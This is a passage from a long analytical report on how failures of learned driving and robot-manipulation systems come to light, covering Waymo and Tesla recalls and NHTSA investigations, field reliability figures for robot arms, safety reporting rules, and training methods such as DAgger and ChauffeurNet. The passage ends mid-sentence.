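Incidents continued after the update. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, which checks whether a recall solved the problem and covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) describes the agency's opening document, RQ26006, in which NHTSA wrote that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA will examine what caused them. It marked the total number of incidents as confidential.

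The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. The fault had been in service for about two months before the fix, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. Incidents could have become several times rarer and still been more numerous in the longer period. Some of the later ones may also have had other causes, as the January case did. Outsiders can't calculate whether the rate fell without the total and the dates. Waymo has said it made significant improvements and has had no citations since March.

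The count still reflects badly on Waymo's process. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, describes an Austin incident in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. If the original fault caused any of the later incidents, Waymo's validation of the fix missed it; otherwise, the first investigation had not found every fault that could make a car pass a school bus.

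### Flooded roads and closed freeways

Waymo filed four more recalls in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers flooded roads, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers freeway construction zones. The details of the two November recalls come from Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

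| Filed in 2026 | Vehicles or systems | Fault | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | 3,791 | On faster roads, a car may slow but not stop for a flooded lane | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| 12 June | 3,871 | A car may enter a freeway construction zone and drive through at speed | No freeway driving until a software update |
| 19 November | 4,488 | A car may enter a closed freeway lane and carry on | No freeway driving; no final fix by 30 November |
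| 19 November | 4,488 | A car may not respond properly to a person directing traffic | Software update, finished on 6 November |

The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but slowed the car and drove in anyway, so better detection would not have helped. Waymo narrowed the operational design domain the same day, using weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

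Waymo's freeway failures came in several rounds. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones that the road authorities had planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving, took steps to improve its awareness of closures, and returned to the freeways. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo withdrew from freeways again while it looked for the causes. It found that the software had put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

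The June update addressed both causes and also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June. Waymo's cars were in eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates one of the incidents to 5 November, when three cars entered a closure on US 101 near Burlingame. On 6 November, according to Rivers, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

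California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order covers both passenger service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026), so Waymo can't test a fix there without a person in the car. The ban lasts until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then suspended freeway service across the country, in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

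The last recall in the table followed a collision. A Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly hid the officer from view. A human driver would normally remember that the officer was there.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving

NHTSA has two investigations into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a supervised system built around imitating human driving. One concerns glare, airborne dust and other conditions that reduce camera visibility. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and relies on software to detect when the camera images have become too poor. NHTSA is examining whether this detector, a kind of runtime monitor, warns the driver in time.

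NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes the agency had identified by March 2026, in which one person died and one was injured. Tesla's FSD system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further similar crashes, and in each the system had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

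The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted the required crash report seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an update to the detector the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had received it. It upgraded the case, which covers an estimated 2.4 million vehicles, to an engineering analysis, a more detailed investigation that may lead to a recall.

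NHTSA opened the second investigation, into traffic violations, in October 2025. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) cites 58 reported incidents at that point, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. In most of the reports, the car drove through a red light or entered a lane meant for oncoming traffic. In six of the crashes, the car had entered an intersection against a red light, in at least some cases after coming to a full stop. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action. A repair for one intersection may not help at others with a similar layout.

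The driver is supposed to catch such mistakes, so NHTSA is asking whether drivers had enough warning. In some of the lane changes, the system gave the driver little notice or opportunity to intervene. Even an attentive driver may be much less able to stop a car that sets off through a red light without warning than to correct one that drifts slowly out of its lane.

Some crashes in Teslas with Full Self-Driving switched on are not the software's fault. In one fatal crash, the driver had overridden the system (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

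### Did imitation cause these failures?

None of the filings lists imitation as a cause, and most contain too little information to tell whether it was one. In the school-bus case, Waymo changed its method for predicting what other road users will do. Developers usually train such predictors on recorded traffic, but Waymo did not explain how it had trained this one, or whether the priority-vehicle feature was learned or written by hand. Waymo's explanation points to a conflict between two parts of the software rather than a bad habit learned from people, although five other vehicles also passed the bus in Austin that January morning.

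The freeway failure looks more like the result of a badly weighted objective than an error in imitating human drivers. Waymo wrote that its system was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", which resembles the problem of combining many driving goals into one reward. But a network trained on human driving could also learn the wrong priorities if its data contained few closed lanes. The cause of the flooded-road failure is also unclear. Recordings of people stopping at deep water on a fast road must be scarce, which would make stopping there hard to learn by imitation, but an engineer could also have set a threshold for stopping too high.

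Of these failures, Tesla's traffic violations are the most plausibly caused by imitation. A policy that learns from human drivers when to cross into an oncoming lane, for instance to avoid a puddle, can also learn to cross at the wrong time. But imitation is only part of Tesla's training, and a misread traffic light would produce the same violation whatever the training method. In the visibility crashes, NHTSA is investigating the cameras and the detector, not how the network learned to steer.

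To establish the cause, investigators would need to replay the incident with the same software and then change one component at a time. They would also need to know what the training data contained. Companies can do this analysis internally, but none of the recall reports includes one.

### How failures come to light, and how they stay hidden

NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. The process moved quickly after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the formal report five days later. NHTSA received the report that day and opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a school street at drop-off time, according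 to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

A system built on crash reports can easily miss a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. The Atlanta incident reached NHTSA through the media. Austin's 19 violations came to light because the district monitored its buses, and the bus in the January case had cameras to record vehicles that ignore its stop arms. A car that makes an equally dangerous mistake at an ordinary crossing may leave no record outside the company. In the Tesla traffic inquiry, 44 of the 58 incidents came from complaints to NHTSA, which depend on someone noticing the problem and reporting it.

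Crash reports are also incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying crashes that happened while the system was in use. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting during part of the period. The fatal crash went unreported for seven months, which shows how long a known type of failure can remain on the road without the regulator hearing about it.

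When NHTSA suspects a defect, it usually opens a preliminary evaluation, which may lead to an engineering analysis. The company can decide to issue a recall at any point. It then files a report describing the defect, the number of vehicles, the sequence of events and the remedy, and amends the report if the remedy changes. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the letter acknowledging Waymo's June recall, also calls for eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones.

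The recall procedure dates from a time when a recall meant replacing a part at a garage. A robotaxi company that owns its whole fleet doesn't need to write to owners or send cars to dealers. In the school-bus case, Waymo updated every affected car within 13 days, far faster than a carmaker could replace a faulty brake. But installing new software on every car doesn't show that it fixed the fault.

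### Are the cars still safer than human drivers?

A fleet can break traffic rules repeatedly and still injure fewer people per mile than human drivers. Waymo's current claim, as Rivers reports it, is that its cars are in 95% fewer serious crashes. The underlying calculation is

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes per mile ÷ human crashes per mile).

The human crash rate is the hardest part of the comparison to get right. It should come from the same cities and types of road as Waymo's, and use the same definition of a serious crash. Comparisons of serious crashes are fairer because people often don't report minor ones, whereas Waymo has to. They are also less precise because serious crashes are rare. Suppose human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over a certain distance and Waymo had one. That is a 95% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval from chance alone runs from about 72%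 to 99.9%. Deaths are even rarer. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet that drove 200 million miles as safely as average would have about two or three.

Waymo has an interest in the result, and its choice of benchmark affects the size of the reduction. But if the true human crash rate were half what Waymo assumed, the reduction would still be 90%. It is therefore reasonable to believe that Waymo's cars cause far fewer serious crashes than people do on the roads where they operate.

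That average covers every type of road and every software release, which limits what it can reveal about a particular failure. The school-bus fault affected only a small part of the total mileage, and a car that passes a bus is counted only if it hits someone. The average also doesn't show how Waymo compares with human drivers in freeway construction zones. An overall score can hide a weakness here, as it did in the simulated turns.

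The comparison with human drivers matters for deciding how cautious a developer should be. If each robotaxi trip replaces a more dangerous trip with a human driver, withdrawing the service until every fault is fixed would lead to more injuries. This argument is strongest for the service as a whole and much weaker for a single known fault. Waymo could have kept its taxis running in Austin and stopped them near schools for an hour or two a day, as the school district had asked.

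The evidence for Tesla is weaker. Tesla says FSD is 10 times safer than human drivers, and senators have asked the company to prove it (CarScoops, *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, 2026). Tesla's crash rates measure FSD and its supervising driver together, not FSD alone. If the data problems that Tesla described to NHTSA also affect its published figures, those rates would leave out some crashes.

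### Who bears the costs?

| Cost | Examples | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Injury and death | One death in the Tesla visibility crashes; 23 reported injuries in the traffic inquiry | People in the car and people in its path |
| Exposure to danger | Children at school buses; workers in closed lanes | People who never agreed to take part |
| Recalls and repairs | Five Waymo recalls in under a year | The company |
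| Finding and investigating faults | Bus footage, complaints, federal inquiries | School districts, drivers and taxpayers, as well as the company |
| Withdrawn service | No freeway trips in five areas | Passengers and the company |
| Repeat failures | Closed lanes in April, May, October and November | The same road workers and drivers, exposed again |
| Lost trust | California's freeway ban | The company, and possibly its competitors |

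Waymo passengers and Tesla owners choose to use these systems, but a child getting off a bus or a worker behind a row of cones has no choice about being exposed to them. These bystanders also gain little directly from the systems, although they would benefit if the roads became safer overall. Austin's school district tried to reduce its students' exposure but had no power to do more than ask.

A Tesla driver remains responsible for obeying traffic law even when the software starts the manoeuvre. A fault that Tesla did not find before release can therefore lead to a fine, an insurance claim or a prosecution for one of its customers.

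Direct penalties for Waymo were small. Austin charges $300 for a school-bus violation, so tickets for all 19 documented cases would have totaled $5,700. Losing access to freeways is more serious. Trips between distant parts of Los Angeles or the Bay Area take much longer on ordinary streets, and some passengers will choose a human driver. Curry warned in June that monthly withdrawals could start to affect customers' confidence (*Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*).

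Repeated failures are particularly damaging to trust because each repair comes with an assurance that the cars are ready to return. California's regulator banned Waymo from freeways after the company had already restricted, updated and resumed its freeway service, and gave "recurring incursions" into construction zones as a reason. Waymo said it was working with state officials to resume freeway driving (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It now has to convince the regulator that its cars are ready, which it could largely decide for itself before the ban.

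## What does late discovery cost in robotic manipulation?

When a robot arm fails at work, it usually spoils one item or holds up one workstation, and few people outside the company hear about it. The public record of these failures is therefore much thinner than for cars, and consists mainly of figures that developers chose to publish and a handful of lawsuits.

### How manipulation failures differ from driving failures

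A car mostly has to avoid touching things, whereas a robot arm has to touch them in the right place and with the right force. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. Abuelsamen explains that the equations of motion also change abruptly whenever a contact begins or ends, because a finger is either touching an object or not, and it can push but not pull. The hand often hides the object from the camera as well.

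*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes failures in deployment as costly, difficult to diagnose and often irreversible. Even a mistake that breaks nothing can end the task. In the real-robot trials of *The Imitator Game* (2026), policies often grasped a mug but then didn't lift it high enough to hang on a rack, or didn't line it up.

A robot arm bolted to a table can usually stop safely where it is, while a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash.

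### Long tasks and large numbers

Suppose clearing a table takes ten stages and the robot succeeds at each one 95% of the time. If the stages are independent, it completes the whole task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To complete 99% of tasks, it would need to succeed at each stage about 99.9% of the time.

Being able to try again makes a big difference. If the robot notices each failure and gets one more attempt with the same 95% chance, each stage succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole ten-stage task about 98%. If one stage allows no second attempt, because a failure there breaks the cup, the task's success rate falls to about 93%.

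The stages of a real task are seldom independent. In simulated trials for *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026), most failures to place a can began with an imprecise grasp in the previous stage, which let the can slip during the move. A developer who tests the placing stage with a well-gripped can will therefore overestimate its success rate.

A short task has a similar problem if the robot repeats it often enough. At 1,000 operations a day, a robot that is 99% reliable fails about ten times a day. The same robot would complete a 50-item demonstration without a mistake about 60% of the time, so a customer could easily see a perfect demonstration and then have about ten failures on the first day of use.

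### What developers report from the field

Rivière and Denain collected performance figures for robots in commercial use. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts from Weave Robotics, whose robots fold laundry, and Ultra, whose robots pack online orders. Both companies run Physical Intelligence's models. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, by Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues at Siemens (2026), describes a packing trial. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives totals for a pilot in South Carolina.

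| Robot and job | Setting | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| DYNA-1, folding napkins | One 24-hour run | 99.4% success on over 850 napkins, no human help |
| DYNA, folding towels | 10 commercial clients, three months | 99% of over 200,000 towels accepted |
| Ultra, packing orders | Customer's warehouse, one full shift | 96.4% autonomy |
| Weave, folding laundry | San Francisco laundromat | Half as many interventions per load after a change in training data |
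| Siemens, packing accessory bags | Factory floor, about two weeks | Success rate below expectations |
| Figure 02, loading sheet metal | BMW plant, 11 months | Over 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours |
| Loki, cleaning | Campuses and offices, over six months | Remote control needed in many unusual cases |

The towel figures are the strongest evidence of reliable work over a long period. They still imply about 2,000 rejected towels, or roughly 22 a day across the ten clients. Towels are simple and uniform, and a badly folded one only needs folding again. It is also unclear how much of this reliability comes from imitation learning, since *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) presents DYNA-1 as an example of continuous autonomous improvement.

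Ultra's 96.4% autonomy figure is harder to interpret. If it is a share of time, remote staff were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift, which could mean three long interventions or a hundred short ones. A robot can also pack an order badly without anyone stepping in, so the figure doesn't measure success. Physical Intelligence doesn't give an hourly intervention rate for the shift or any figures for damaged goods or downtime.

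The Siemens trial is more informative because the team analysed its failures. The robot had to take a transparent bag from a pile and tuck it into a box so that the lid would close flat. Each bag contained a manual and a cable. Engineers kept the lighting and the position of the box constant, recorded 2,535 demonstrations on site and fine-tuned Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model. They began with easy arrangements of bags and required at least 70% success before moving on to a harder round.

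In the final tests with realistic piles, the contents of the bag ended up on top of the product in 65% of failed attempts. The robot picked up several bags at once in 23%, did not push the bag fully into the box in 15% and grasped it badly in 15%. Some attempts involved more than one error. Zhu and colleagues traced a large share of the failures to poor camera views. They do not give the success rate, but their percentages are possible only with at least 13 failures in each trial of 30 bags, so the robot packed at most 57% correctly.

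At BMW, two Figure robots placed metal parts on a fixture for a conventional robot to weld, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* lists the targets as more than 99% correct placement per shift and no human interventions. It also reports that the robot's forearm was prone to hardware faults, which training the policy better would not have prevented. Across 90,000 parts, a 99% target would allow about 900 misplaced ones. The totals don't show how often people had to help, or how much of the work relied on imitation learning.

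Warehouse picking is more dependable. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that the best deployments exceed 99% reliability and may reach 99.9%. This is partly because companies can design the warehouse around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan arm, for instance, works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle an item. The older systems of Covariant, a maker of picking robots, also passed 99% at hundreds of sites, but the company's newer general-purpose model has no independent deployment on that scale. For private homes, the evidence is still mostly demonstrations.

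The clearest figures for interventions come from a test bench. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) trained four publicly available models on the same demonstrations and had them move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries between bins. The operator had to trigger a safety stop in 2.0% to 18.6% of runs, depending on the model. The model with the fewest stops typically failed by dropping items, so it was not the safest choice for the goods. *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), a presentation of the same benchmark, reports about four minutes between human assists, or 15 an hour.

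One model's completion rate differed by 22 percentage points depending on whether the camera and a bin were on the same side of the bench or opposite sides. A customer could easily change this layout when rearranging a workstation.

### What a failure costs

Ten failures a day can be trivial or expensive, depending on what happens in each. If a remote operator can fix each one in 30 seconds, they take up five minutes. If each breaks a $20 glass, they cost $200 a day, or $73,000 a year. If each stops a production line for five minutes, the factory loses 50 minutes of output a day. These amounts are illustrative, but it is hard to estimate cost from a success rate unless the developer also reports what happened in the failures.

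Downtime can spread beyond the robot. *Eluna* (2026), which describes an AI system for diagnosing warehouse conveyor faults, notes that a single degraded station can back up the main conveyor and reduce the whole building's output within minutes. Undetected failures can cost even more. A box that won't close is obvious on the packing line, but a missing cable may go unnoticed until the customer opens the box.

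### Surgical robots

Imitation learning is attractive for surgical robots because surgeons still control most of them by hand, so hospitals can record demonstrations during routine operations. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation to pick up a needle and place a ring over a post. On a real surgical robot, they trained policies to pull back tissue and insert a shunt, a small tube. None of the work involved patients.

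The researchers studied 20 kinds of failure, including missed grasps, slipping needles, lost grip on tissue, blood on the camera and a frozen video feed. Some have no close equivalent in an ordinary gripper. Cables drive the instruments, so slack and friction can make the tip's movement differ from the command. A policy may then output the same action as the expert and still move the tip to the wrong place.

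Of the 320 failures in the study, 90 occurred naturally and the researchers caused the other 230 on purpose, so the total doesn't show how often these policies fail. But the 90 natural failures show that demonstrations alone didn't make the policies dependable. A needle that slips on a bench delays the task by a few seconds, but inside a patient it could tear tissue, and the surgeon might have very little time to take over. Collecting failures from real operations is therefore much harder to justify than collecting them from a laundry.

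### Injuries and safety complaints

Robots injured and killed people long before they learned from demonstrations. In 1979, a parts-retrieval machine at a Ford casting plant in Michigan killed a worker, Robert Williams. Conventional industrial robots repeat programmed movements, often with great force, and a typical danger is that someone enters the work area while the machine can still move. Fences guard against this, as do interlocks that cut the power when a gate opens. Both are much less useful for a robot that runs a learned policy and is meant to work next to people, and its movements are also harder to predict.

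Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid developer Figure, sued the company on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure dismissed several of his concerns because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, and that it fired him days after he raised them with executives. He says he warned that the robots could fracture a human skull. Futurism reports that the complaint describes a malfunctioning robot that narrowly missed an employee and left a gash a quarter of an inch deep in a steel refrigerator door.

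Ngo (2025) reports in *Engineer says he was fired after warning* that Figure denies the allegations. The complaint doesn't establish that a policy trained by imitation caused the punch, which could also have come from a fault in a motor, a sensor or ordinary control software. If the account is accurate, though, a test near an employee revealed a hazard that Figure should have found with nobody in reach.

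Injury claims over delivery robots involve navigation rather than manipulation, but they suggest that even a small, slow machine can hurt someone. *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (KYMA, 2026) describes a claim that a Starship robot knocked down a parking attendant at a university garage in 2023. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports that a cyclist in New Jersey says another company's robot hit him and that he plans to sue. Both are allegations, and neither is evidence that imitation learning failed.

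Humanoids pose a further problem because they can fall over when their power is cut. In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid designed to work close to people, which *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) calls a milestone for the industry. The robot drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner, according to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). Kneeling probably makes a fall less dangerous, but the robot has to detect the person in time. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

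### Who has to report a robot failure?

Several general US safety laws require reports that can involve robots, but none is specific to robots in the way that NHTSA's crash-reporting order is specific to automated vehicles.

- Employers must report a work-related death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration within eight hours, and a hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours. They don't have to state whether a learned policy was controlling the machine.
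- Manufacturers of consumer products must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about defects that could create a substantial hazard. The commission generally keeps these reports confidential unless it takes action, such as a recall.
- Manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration, which publishes the reports in a searchable database.

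The medical rule is most like the vehicle rule because it can cover a malfunction that hurt nobody. A surgical robot's near miss with a patient might therefore appear in a public database, while a factory humanoid's near miss with a worker probably would not. The workplace rule also doesn't cover broken goods, stopped production lines or repeated interventions.

Without a common record, one company can't easily learn from another's failures, and a regulator can't tell whether ten near misses at ten companies have the same cause. The regulator also can't calculate an injury rate, which would require the robots' operating hours as well. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents, but its entry on the Figure case, *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), is an AI-generated summary of the lawsuit. The public learned of the alleged near miss only because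 a former employee went to court.

A reporting duty could be limited to injuries, unexpected contact with people and near misses involving dangerous force, since reporting every dropped cup would produce a lot of paperwork and little useful knowledge. Each report could include the software version and who or what was in control. Companies would probably object to revealing trade secrets, but a regulator could publish the type of failure and the outcome without the training data.

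### When is it reasonable to let robots fail in service?

Developers have a good reason to put robots to work before they are fully reliable. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, researchers from Physical Intelligence explain that the internet has no ready supply of robot action data, so they have to create their own. Song and colleagues also note that physical data is expensive to collect and that simulation has limits. A robot at a customer's site earns money while it encounters objects and arrangements that nobody thought to record.

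Weave's experience supports this argument. After Physical Intelligence included Weave's data in the model's initial training, interventions per laundry load fell by half and repeated missed grasps fell by 42%. This comparison shows that data from the job helped, but not that the failures in that data were what helped. Training robots on human corrections may add to the benefit.

The argument works well for a towel-folding robot that moves slowly and is too weak to hurt anyone. Its mistakes are easy to see and reverse, and the customer has agreed to them. The argument is weaker when the robot holds a knife or a hot pan, since even a gentle arm can cause a serious injury with either. It also fails if nobody notices the mistakes, because the company then bears the losses but learns nothing, and may even train its next model on recordings of failed work.

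Late discovery can also matter more as a fleet grows. One robot that fails ten times a day may be a minor nuisance, but 500 such robots fail 5,000 times a day, and a faulty update can reach all of them at once. A developer could start with a few robots and add more only as the failure rate falls.

Engineers can find some failures before a robot reaches a customer. The Siemens robot's tendency to grab several transparent bags at once would probably show up in any bench test with a realistic pile of them. For heavy machines, a scale model can reveal some failures. *Integration of Vision-Language-Action Control for Autonomous Forklift Unloading with Limited Real-World Data* (2026) describes a learned policy that unloads goods with a forklift one-fourteenth of full size. A collision at that size does little harm, so engineers can let the policy make mistakes. The scale model can't reproduce the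 momentum of a full-size truck or the way a tall load sways, so engineers would still have to test the real truck for those effects in an area without people before using it in a warehouse.

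## Which training methods bring failures out before release?

Behavior cloning trains a policy on recorded demonstrations without letting it act, so the policy's own mistakes don't appear during training. Other methods let the policy act before training ends, or add artificial mistakes to the demonstrations, so engineers see some failures while they are easier to fix.

### DAgger

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, trains a policy on the situations it gets itself into. Ross and colleagues describe it as a loop:

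1. The expert drives, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action.
3. The engineers add these labelled situations to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds and keep the policy that does best in validation.

If the first policy drifts towards the kerb on the right, the next round of data includes views of that kerb getting closer, each labelled "steer left". In early rounds, engineers can also let the expert control a random share of the steps, because a poor policy may otherwise end up in situations that a better one would never reach.

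A series of imagined drives, each T steps long, shows why the cost of errors grows only linearly. The policy controls every step of the first drive. The expert takes over for the last step of the second, the last two steps of the third, and so on until it controls the whole drive. Neighbouring drives differ only in who controls a single step. If the policy and the expert would act alike at that step, the two drives have the same cost. If they would act differently, the costs differ by at most u, the maximum added cost of one mistake when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The policy disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the situations it reaches by itself, so the T differences add up to at most uTε.

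DAgger makes this ε small by retraining on all the data collected so far. Averaged over the rounds, the policies do nearly as well as the best single policy for all the collected situations. Each round's situations come from that round's policy, so at least one policy must have a low error in the situations it encounters. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT.

The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss (roughly, a bowl shape with one lowest point), which deep networks don't have. It also guarantees little if no available policy can match the expert across all those situations. When the expert can't recover from a mistake, such as a crash, the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

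Step 2 is also a closed-loop test, so engineers can see in each round where the current policy fails. But that policy is unfinished, and on a real road it may steer into a parked car before the expert's label can correct it.

### Letting a person take over

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out a second difficulty with human experts. In DAgger, the expert's steering either has no effect on the car or takes effect only at random moments. People steer by watching how the vehicle responds, so their labels get worse if the response is missing or seems delayed.

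In human-gated DAgger, the policy drives until the expert judges the situation unsafe. The expert then takes the wheel, brings the car back to safety and returns control. The computer records the expert's actions only during these recoveries.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger in a real car, with a separate safety driver on board, that had to weave between simulated stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. They trained a first policy on 10,000 examples of human driving, then refined it in five rounds of about 2,000 labels each. In the first 5,000 recorded moments of testing, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision. The DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The researchers caution that they had too little data from the car for firm conclusions. In simulation, where they had more data, HG-DAgger learned faster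 and more steadily than DAgger.

The takeovers also help locate weaknesses. The policy consisted of several networks, and the researchers measured its uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. They set a threshold based on the uncertainty at the moments when the expert took over. Simulated drives that started above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as drives that started below it. Before release, a developer could use these uncertainty estimates to choose where to collect more data.

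This safety requires an attentive expert for every hour of practice. Kelly and colleagues say the method doesn't suit tasks where people can't quickly recognize danger and react, which might include supervising a car that sets off without warning at a red light. If the expert overlooks or tolerates a mistake, nobody labels it. Because the expert steps in early, the developer also doesn't find out whether the policy would have recovered unaided, though replaying the moment in a simulator could help answer that.

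A company could collect similar data when customers take over from a Level 2 system, but by then the failures are already happening in service.

### Synthetic mistakes

Engineers can also create mistakes on a computer, without putting a car at risk. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) did this at Waymo in *ChauffeurNet* after finding that imitating 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving, was not enough. With imitation alone, their network sometimes hit a car parked on a narrow street or got stuck behind it, even though it received a top-down drawing of the road and surrounding vehicles and didn't have to interpret camera images.

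ChauffeurNet created driving mistakes by altering short recorded paths. It kept each path's start and end, shifted the midpoint by up to half a metre forwards, backwards or sideways, and turned the car's heading there by up to 60 degrees. It then fitted a smooth curve through the three points. The network could learn from these examples how to return to its lane from an off-centre position. Each altered example had a tenth of the weight of a real one, to keep the network from learning to swerve.

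They also added penalties for bad outcomes:

loss = w₁ × (differences from the expert) + w₂ × (overlap with other road users + overlap with areas off the road + other terms).

The penalties need the altered paths to work. Recorded drivers don't crash, so a network that copies them closely soon has almost no overlap to correct. Some altered paths run into vehicles or leave the road, which keeps the penalties active throughout training. Because the network shouldn't copy those paths, the final version sets w₁, the weight on the imitation terms, to zero for a random half of the examples, leaving only the second group of terms.

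Each version drove through 20 simulated variants of each situation. When the car started off-centre on the approach to a bend, the version trained by imitation alone never recovered. Also training on altered paths let the car recover in the slower half of the variants, and the final version recovered in all 20. With a parked car ahead, the final version collided in 10% of variants, while every other version collided in about half. In some variants, the car may have approached too fast for any driver to avoid a collision.

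The final version drove far better than pure imitation but had a larger open-loop error on recorded drives, so an open-loop check would have ranked the worse model higher.

The final version also drove a real car, but it had new faults. It was sometimes too aggressive in unusual situations, and in two of the tests with a slow car ahead, it grazed the edge of the road while trying to pass. A version that simply gave imitation less weight did better in the slow-car tests. Synthetic mistakes prepare a policy for errors that engineers can imagine and draw, which may differ from the errors the policy makes on its own. In the turning experiments with openpilot, training on recoveries from artificial pushes taught the policy to correct for those pushes but did not improve ordinary turns.

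### Waymo's combined objective

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, let a Waymo policy drive in simulation and trained it to

maximize E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ × E[log π(a | s)].

The first term is the expected total reward R on the policy's own drives, with γ making later rewards count for less. The second is the behavior-cloning objective on recorded human driving, weighted by λ. The policy learns from both terms in situations that are common in the recordings, and mainly from the reward in situations that are rare.

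The reward measures only two distances, in metres:

- collision reward = min(d − 1, 0), where d is the distance to the nearest vehicle
- off-road reward = −1 − e, limited to between −2 and 0, where e is the distance beyond the road edge and is negative while the car is on the road

Passing 40 centimetres from a parked van therefore gives a reward of −0.6 at each step, and driving half a metre inside the road edge gives −0.5. A car that keeps at least a metre from both gets no penalty. The reward has no terms for traffic lights, comfort or progress, so the policy has to learn these from people.

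The recordings covered over 100,000 miles in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate network ranked segments by how likely an existing Waymo planner was to have a collision or near miss in them. All the methods except reinforcement learning alone did best on the hardest test segments after training on the most difficult 10% of segments. That training set gave these results:

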